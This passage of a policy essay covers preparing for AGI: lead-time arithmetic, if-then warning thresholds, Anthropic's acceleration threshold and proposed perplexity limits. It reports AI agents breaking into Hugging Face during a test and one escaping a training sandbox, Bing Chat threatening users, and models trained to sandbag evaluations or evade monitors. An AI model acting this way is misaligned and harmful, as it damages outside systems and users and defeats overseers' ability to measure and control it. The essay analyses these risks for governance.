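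Involving the people who will make the decision also helps. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise that CIGI ran in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Officials who have helped to build a scenario are more likely to remember and trust it than those who receive a report. The organisers could also choose a decision that is still open, such as whether to fund backup communications in next year's budget, and ask the responsible official for a preference before and after the exercise. If no official ever changes a preference after such exercises, the organisers should redesign them.

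Results also have to arrive while they are still useful. The RAND review warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s. While RAND was preparing the review, four companies released major new models within 25 days. Language models wrote most of the first drafts, and RAND's researchers then had to remove invented citations and outdated facts. Faster drafting helps, but a government also needs to decide in advance which parts of a scenario it will recheck every month. The labour ministry would recheck the two uncertainties that separate its four futures, because a change in either could mean that it now needs a policy it had set aside.

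## Deciding how early to act when forecasts disagree

Suppose a labour ministry has two forecasts. One gives AGI a better than even chance of arriving within six years, and the other has a median arrival date of 2057. The ministry can act without settling which is right. It has to decide for each measure whether to start now or later, and that depends less on the median date than on the measure's lead time, the number of years between deciding on the measure and having it ready.

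### Lead time and the break-even chance

If a measure takes L years to complete, the ministry can start slightly later and still finish in time if AGI is more than L years away, but any delay leaves the country less prepared if AGI arrives sooner. The relevant forecast is therefore the probability that AGI arrives within L years. Preparing now is worthwhile when that probability, multiplied by the loss that an early start would avoid, is greater than the cost of preparing early.

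Suppose preparing early costs $1 billion and avoids $20 billion of losses if AGI arrives within the lead time. Preparing early then breaks even if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is 1/20, or 5%.

For a short timeline, the ministry could use a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made earlier in 2026, before his latest revision. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, divides it by US presidential term: a 28% chance by January 2029, another 35% by January 2033 and another 13% by January 2037. For a long timeline, it could use the LEAP experts' chance of about 20% by the end of 2039, or about 1.5 percentage points a year if spread evenly. The two forecasts define AGI differently, but the definitions are close enough to show how the rule works.

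| Lead time | Chance, short timeline | Expected saving | Chance, long timeline | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% | $5.6 billion | 3% | $0.6 billion |
| 6 years | 63% | $12.6 billion | 9% | $1.8 billion |
| 10 years | 76% | $15.2 billion | 15% | $3.1 billion |

The six-year and ten-year measures are worth starting now under both forecasts, even though the LEAP experts' median is three decades away. The two-year measure is worth starting now only under the short timeline.

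The rule overstates the benefit of starting early on measures that achieve nothing until they are complete. A half-trained team of inspectors would be of some use if AGI arrived early, but a law that parliament had not yet passed would not. Starting an all-or-nothing measure early helps only if AGI arrives after the measure is ready but before it would have been ready with a later start. A six-year measure will be ready around the beginning of 2033 if the ministry starts now, and in 2037 if it waits four years. The chance that AGI arrives between those dates is 13% on the short timeline and 6% on the long one, so the expected savings from starting now are $2.6 billion and $1.2 billion. Starting now still pays under both timelines, but it no longer looks far more valuable under the short one, because most of that timeline's probability falls before 2033.

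Ord applies similar reasoning to his own work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation dramatically) will come first. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that needs ten years would keep only 24%.

The answer also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the avoided loss were $20 trillion instead of $20 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 0.005%, and almost any spending would pass the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns about this problem and adds that the downsides of acting too early are easy to overlook. For example, nobody can count the research abandoned because of a badly written rule.

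In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but AI risk has no comparable record or precise model, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They add that some policies might increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of avoiding the $20 billion loss and a 40% chance of adding another $20 billion to it. The expected loss avoided is then $4 billion, and the break-even chance rises from 5% to 25%.

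This is a good reason to distrust the rule for policies that could do either good or harm, such as limiting who may build powerful models. The rule is still useful for showing what a planner has to believe to justify a decision. A ministry that turns down the six-year measure at these costs is assuming that the chance of AGI within six years is below 5%, which is lower than even the long timeline implies.

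Early arrival may also do more damage than late arrival. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 1% that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. Ord therefore recommends that governments prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* thinks most of them should instead concentrate on short timelines, because their work can make more difference there.

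### Which measures pay under both timelines

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates measures that help whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives several examples of the second kind.

| Measure | Worth it if AGI comes by 2030? | Worth it if AGI comes after 2040? |
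|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Channels for international coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed safety plans that use existing techniques | Yes | Probably not, as the techniques will have changed |
| Recruiting school and university students into AI safety | Mostly too late | Yes |
| Building an AI safety research community in China | Mostly too late | Yes |
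| Waiting for job losses before changing workforce policy | No | Yes |

People with very different expectations recommend many of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, guessed in 2025 that transformative AI would arrive between 2029 and 2035. All three favour "no regrets" measures, which help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor's measures include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

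Such lists leave out the hardest choices. Narayanan and Kapoor also support releasing AI models openly and encouraging competition between developers, which they think would make society more resilient. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether to adopt these policies depends on what kind of AI is coming, which no-regrets spending can't determine.

A planner can sometimes adapt a measure that suits one timeline to suit both by separating the slow part from the expensive part. For example, the ministry can start work now on the law and the system for paying displaced workers, at modest cost, and delay the payments until people need them.

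### When waiting for information is worth it

Passing the break-even test does not always mean a planner should act at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, sums up the standard finding that a company should generally want more than a small expected gain before making an investment that is hard to undo, because committing gives up the chance to learn more first.

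Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the relevant period, and a ministry can spend $1 billion on a measure that would save $20 billion if it does. Acting now has an expected gain of $1 billion. If the ministry could instead wait a year for evidence that settled the question, it would spend the money only in the 10% of cases where the measure was needed. It would gain $19 billion in those cases, so the expected gain from waiting would be $1.9 billion.

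This assumes that the delay does no harm. Waiting would lose its whole advantage if the extra year made the measure too late in 47% of the cases where AGI arrives. The case for waiting is also weaker if the measure can be undone. If the ministry could recover 80% of its money when the measure proved unnecessary, acting now would gain an expected $1.72 billion. Waiting would then be better only if it made the measure too late in fewer than one case in ten.

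Reversible steps should therefore usually come early, while irreversible ones need stronger evidence. Hiring AI testers on two-year contracts is easy to undo. Repealing a law is harder, which is partly why Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have written computing power thresholds into law, and Ball says they were out of date before the governor vetoed it. He also said publicly which new AI abilities would change his mind, including models reflecting and catching their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that models could now do this, and he supported the bill's successor, SB 53, a year later.

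Waiting worked for Ball because the evidence came quickly. But he expects the politics of AI to become coarser, and one of his readers replied that good laws may become harder to pass while people wait for certainty.

Climate policy involves a similar choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon cross a tipping point. AGI looks more like the second case. Ord expects the uncertainty about its date to last until it is almost here, when only blunt responses will be left. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for intervening can weaken even as the evidence improves. For example, closing borders works best before anyone knows how dangerous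 a virus is, and does little once it has spread.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind responds to this dilemma by working now on some severe risks and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them. It expects to foresee the deferred risks in time as long as safety research speeds up along with AI development. This condition is demanding because, if AI speeds up the work on new abilities more than the work on safety, some deferred risks could arrive before anyone is ready.

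Governments can also produce the evidence they are waiting for. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent because these can produce more evidence. They list 15 process rules that governments could adopt immediately, including requirements to register advanced models, report serious incidents and publish risk assessments.

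Without such rules, developers decide what outsiders learn. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. People who ask for evidence about AI may be sincere, but this history is a reason to ask what they would do to get it. Independent assessments could be expensive, but most of the rules cost little, and a government can drop any that prove useless.

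### Objections to planning for AGI

Some critics think planning for AGI is a mistake. Most of their objections are good arguments against particular ways of planning. Only the objection that predictions are unreliable could rule out planning altogether.

Several critics say planning for AGI feeds hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of salvation and apocalypse make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable whether or not anyone can build it, and help a few companies gain money and control. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that researchers who pursue AGI lose sight of what people need. The philosopher Seth Lazar answers such objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that working out what would follow if an AI had certain abilities cannot plausibly add to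 the hype, and that calling something hype does not refute evidence of progress.

Lazar is right about the evidence but too confident that readers will keep the "if" in mind. Readers drop conditions and caveats, as newspapers did with AI 2027. The objection is therefore a reason against publicising dramatic dates and relying on companies' own claims, but not against independent testing, which makes hype easier to expose.

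Critics also complain that AGI draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present dangers. But the experiments measured what people worry about, and a ministry can still divert money from present problems to AGI. It can reduce this conflict by choosing measures that help with both, such as incident reporting.

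Lazar adds that anticipation has already prevented some harm. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed ways to avoid it. Lazar thinks this is why the damage has been smaller than many feared. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

Critics also object that planners treat technology as if it had one fixed course. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that present AGI as the next stage of human history. The essays omit the possibilities of developing AGI more slowly or under different institutions, rather than arguing against them, and the people whose lives AGI would change most have no part in choosing the goal.

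Lazar proposes identifying hazards and opportunities instead of predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents would enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have great power, so the agents will probably concentrate power further unless someone intervenes. This approach improves the analysis of AGI's effects but does not answer the complaint about its arrival. The break-even rule has the same weakness, because it treats the chance of AGI by a given year as fixed, although governments can change it. A good set of options therefore includes slowing AGI development or changing its direction.

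Recent events give the most support to the objection that talk of AGI fuels a race between states. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread among US policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas led to a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from building it first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race with China began largely as a fiction, promoted in the West by people who stood to gain from it, while the real race was between American companies. Liu and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) compares the alarm over a Chinese model in January 2025 with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Ojanen and colleagues note that AI companies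 often use this race rhetoric to limit oversight.

A government can take AGI seriously without racing to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the case for racing, including that AGI would give its owner decisive power over everyone else and that a rival is racing or soon will be. If no rival is racing, a country has no urgent need to hurry. Concern about AGI can also lead rivals to cooperate. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Donald Trump said on November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds few details, so this is so far only a statement of intent. The objection to racing is strong against plans meant to win the race, but it has little force against a plan to pay unemployed office workers, which gives no other country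 a reason to speed up.

### Lazar's technological horizon

A long record of forecasts supports the objection that predictions about AGI are unreliable. An analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, cited in RAND's review, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed forecasts. Planners can allow for unreliable dates by using a wide range of them, as in the break-even table. But they can't choose measures to prepare for AGI if nobody can say anything useful about what it would be like or what it would do.

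Lazar accepts part of this objection by limiting how far ahead planners should look. He calls the limit the technological horizon. Inside it are the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and about the society that will use it. Planners working inside the horizon ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if today's systems gained abilities that they might realistically acquire. Lazar thinks such work is most needed when four conditions hold:

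- The technology is advancing rapidly.
- Discoveries could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

He thinks AI meets all four, though he calls the second contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technologies usually spread slowly, which would leave more room to wait and see. Lazar replies that companies that conduct or fund advanced AI research already own or control computer systems that every part of society depends on, so a new model can reach billions of people as an update.

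Lazar then asks whether transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has abilities that are hard to foresee in detail, falls within the planning horizon. His answer depends on whether such AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does now when it arrives. Lazar answers yes to both, because he sees a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, probably from the companies that lead now. Researchers could then write the equivalent of standard operating procedures, which governments would adapt at short notice. If either answer is no, he says, this kind of planning is neither feasible nor urgent.

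Lazar's answers are much more convincing for 2028 than for 2040. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and that by 2035 different companies could lead the field and China could have overtaken the United States in chipmaking. The sooner AGI arrives, therefore, the easier it is to foresee but the less time there is to prepare. Lazar is also too quick to say that preparation beyond the horizon would not be urgent. A government that cannot foresee what AGI will look like may still need ten years to train people who can assess it.

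To prepare for AGI arriving by about 2030, the ministry can write detailed procedures for systems like today's and the institutions it already has. To prepare for arrival after 2040, it should spend less on detailed rules and more on skilled staff, good data and laws that parliament can easily amend.

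## Setting warning thresholds and agreeing the response in advance

A planner who postpones a measure until there is more evidence has to decide what evidence would be enough. Otherwise people will argue about it during the emergency, as officials did in the European tabletop exercises.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. Anthropic has had a safety policy built around such promises since 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The original policy required the company to put stronger safeguards in place if a model could help people make biological weapons.

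### The parts of a commitment, with an example

A commitment needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to measure the indicator, a response, a deadline and a rule about who may waive it. The labour ministry could write one for its payments to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The indicator could come from the audit office's test, in which an AI system qualifies as AGI if it completes 180 of 200 office assignments.

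| Part | The ministry's commitment |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Assignments that the best AI system on general sale does at least as well as a median professional, for no more than that professional's wages |
| Threshold | 100 of the 200 assignments |
| Who measures | The national audit office, every three months, with new assignments each time |
| Response | After one result of 100 or more, hire claims staff and test the payment system; after a second, ask parliament to release the money |
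| Deadline | Hiring starts within 30 days of the first result, and the system is ready within nine months |
| Who may waive it | Only the cabinet, once, for up to 90 days, with published reasons |

The ministry can set the threshold by working backwards from the score at which it must be ready. Suppose that score is 180, and scores have been rising by 20 assignments a quarter. The ministry needs nine months to prepare, and a quarterly test can detect a crossing up to three months late, so it should allow a year. The score would rise by 80 in that time, so the threshold should be 100. If scores start rising by 40 a quarter, an AI could go from 100 to 180 in six months, and the payments would come too late. The commitment should include this formula so that the audit office can lower the threshold without asking permission when progress speeds up.

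The response has two stages because test results also vary by luck. An AI that can do 45% of such assignments would score 100 or more on about one test in eleven. A false alarm would lead the ministry to do some hiring early, which it can reverse, and the chance of two false alarms in a row is below 1%.

The ministry should also decide how to treat a missing result. If it counted as a low result, anyone who wanted to prevent the payments could obstruct the test. It is safer to respond as if the threshold had been crossed.

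### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put billions of dollars into the company in return for rights to the technology it built before AGI, but their contract had no agreed test for when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's board would decide, under a charter that left the word "most" in "most economically valuable work" undefined. OpenAI could therefore have ended some of Microsoft's rights by interpreting "most" loosely, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest the decision.

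In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, but the panel would still have had to choose a definition. In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Five months later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Under the original terms, a similar statement from the board could have led to a very expensive lawsuit.

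Fixed dates suit a commercial contract because both sides can tell when a date has passed. They cannot replace a safety threshold, because the danger depends on what AI can do, but they can serve as a backstop. For example, the labour ministry could promise to review its payments in January 2029 even if no AI system has scored 100 by then.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The most closely watched threshold in late 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, the company can cross this threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

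1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed significantly to research. An extended period covers at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

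Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to achieve this.

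Anthropic reported in August that the speedup from AI was still below a factor of two, but its private estimate was only just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR, the outside evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

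In early November Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. The same week, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra compared this finding with the two conditions and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

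The second condition does seem to be met, because it requires only that AI plausibly contribute a substantial share. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and even the critics' estimate of somewhat less than half is arguably substantial.

The first condition is harder to judge. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the policy has no rule for handling this uncertainty. Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the upper end of the interval counts, is just below it if the central estimate counts, and is well below it if the lower end counts. The baseline also matters. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, but METR thought Anthropic might have had a slow period before late 2025. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

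However, the first condition also covers a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. A company that thinks it may be about to double its rate of progress is at least close to expecting it, and the policy does not specify how far ahead to look. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, though METR's evidence does not prove it. A better rule would have stated which estimate counts. For a dangerous threshold, that should be the upper end, because extra precautions are easier to undo than harm.

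Only Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval to the Risk Reports, in which the company discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. After METR's assessment he wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." This is a fair description of the evidence, but he has a large interest in the company, and crossing the threshold would bring Anthropic extra duties and scrutiny.

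### What Anthropic must do after crossing

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or using its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. The goals include:

- ambitious research projects to protect the models against the world's best-equipped attackers
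- complete logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- systematic checks of how its models behave, including attempts to fool the checks themselves
- an internal team that finds more ways around the models' safeguards than outside bounty hunters do.

Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress on them.

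The firmest new duty is outside review of Risk Reports. Once Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, it must have at least one external reviewer examine any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. The reviewer receives a nearly unredacted version within a week of the board receiving the report, and Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewer.

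Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, so it has time to wait. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained its catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together in capability and at least one has weak safety measures. In that case Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause.

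The policy also allows a long time to pass before outsiders learn that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each covers the company's models up to a date as much as 30 days before publication. If a model crosses a threshold the day after that date, the next regular report could appear almost seven months later. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimates, it would more than triple in the meantime. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, but it has no deadline for making that determination.

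By early December 2026, it appears that nobody had publicly determined that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November as planned. It has taken some steps that would be useful after a crossing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. It has not presented any of this as the response to a crossed threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the if-then commitment had any effect.

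The evaluators could fix a weakness in the November assessment. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Some secrecy may be unavoidable, but a threshold can still work if an outsider who has seen all the secret evidence decides whether it applies. At present Anthropic makes that decision, and METR can only give an opinion on Anthropic's progress.

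### How the wording changed

Anthropic arrived at the current threshold after several rewrites. It introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The October revision also turned an older threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation, instead of triggering stronger safety standards. Anthropic said it no longer thought those abilities required the stronger standards.

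The largest change came in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The company replaced this promise with more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made no sense for a company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead. The critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thought making specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. The review also considers how much Anthropic had benefited from people who believed its earlier promises.

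Readers soon noticed that the new acceleration threshold was ambiguous. Anthropic had written of compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities grow or doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra calculates that doubling the rate of capability growth takes four to nine times as much research labour. Kwa has estimated that coding agents already make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, which would put the company over the threshold if it refers to productivity. Since April, the policy has defined the threshold in terms of capability growth.

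In July Anthropic ruled out another way to cross the threshold. Suppose ideas become so much harder to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, but AI doubles that pace. Overall progress then continues at the old rate, with AI responsible for half of it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. The company admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

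Anthropic publishes a log of these changes, and its reasons are plausible, since vague wording does need correcting. But the April and July changes both ruled out interpretations under which the company would have crossed a threshold sooner, and it made them as its own research was speeding up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes for the board's approval, so the people who judge whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold also help define it.

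A planner can reduce this problem without banning revisions. The ministry, for example, could delay every change to its threshold by a year, except for reductions under the formula. During that year, the audit office would publish results under both the old and new wording. If Anthropic had done this, readers of its August report would have known whether the company had crossed the threshold as defined in April.

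### Shared limits measured by perplexity

Anthropic's argument about its competitors has some force, because if one company stops while its rivals continue, it may achieve little except to put less careful companies in the lead. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to the same limits. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

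OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 half of the time and 1/8 the other half, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss, the other common measure, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, or about 1.39 in this example.

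Such a limit would forbid companies from training models with a perplexity below a certain level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea a week earlier. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about two if he used natural logarithms. He suggested that companies should not cross a first limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example by developing a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

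Perplexity has an advantage over the limits on computing power that some lawmakers have favoured, because it also falls when a company finds a better algorithm. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in California's failed bill SB 1047, so a law based on that threshold alone would not cover them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures, and credits OpenAI for publishing its own scores even though they help competitors.

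Different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic divides each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other divides it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction is no better. An evaluator could make the scores comparable by testing all the models on the same text and calculating perplexity per word or per character.

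Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on pretraining loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The index is Anthropic's own, but Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining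 as a problem with his proposal.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat, which here would mean making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could be very capable in every other way. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they might struggle with subtler ones, because a company can have legitimate reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict.

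The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap in OpenAI's proposal, but companies could still cheat on any of these measures. A company could, for example, train a model to do badly on a capability test, so outside auditors would still be needed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of research work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

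Larsen and colleagues add that a limit on perplexity would not stop companies from discovering better algorithms. Unused algorithms would accumulate, and a company could apply them all at once if it broke the agreement or waited for it to end. A rival could also steal them. The group also thinks existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher through further training alone. They still support the proposal as a start, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gains time and companies could add other limits later.

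The proposal is incomplete as a commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not state where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The measure is the easiest part to agree on because it constrains nobody until someone sets a numerical limit.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

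An event can also serve as a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. An incident like this is much easier to use as a trigger than a rate of progress, because people can decide whether it happened without a statistical estimate, and the victim may report it even if the developer doesn't. But the response begins only after something has gone wrong.

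The public record does not show that OpenAI had decided in advance how to respond to a break-in, though it may have had unpublished internal instructions. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, two months after the break-in, once an AI agent had got out of a training sandbox, an isolated computer environment. OpenAI deserves credit for the pause, which it says had "a real competitive cost". But a company that decides to pause after an incident also decides alone how long the pause lasts and what has to change before it ends. The industry clearly had no agreed response, since OpenAI was still calling in the autumn for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

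Anthropic's policy would not have settled the matter either. A break-in by one of its models would be evidence of what the company calls misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Its plan for that risk is mainly to describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports, and does not automatically halt a test when an agent gets out.

Companies could write such a rule without solving how to measure acceleration or perplexity. If an AI agent gains access to any outside system without permission, the rule could require the developer to stop all tests of that type within an hour, tell the system's owner within a day and publish an account within 30 days. The tests would restart only when an outside evaluator who had seen the full records agreed that the developer had fixed the cause. A false alarm would delay testing by a few days. Companies should agree to the rule before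 the next incident, because afterwards each will know whether its own tests would be delayed.

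## Who does the anticipating: companies, governments and international bodies

A warning sign is useful only if someone with the authority to respond sees it. AI companies see new models months before anyone else, but they earn money by releasing them. Governments can give orders but depend on companies for much of their information. International bodies have very little power to give orders, and their main strength is that they include countries with no leading AI company.

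### The OECD's five elements

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has a framework for governing new technologies before their effects are clear. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the framework's five elements to AI in general. Each element can also become a task in preparing for AGI.

| Element | What the OECD does or recommends | A possible AGI task |
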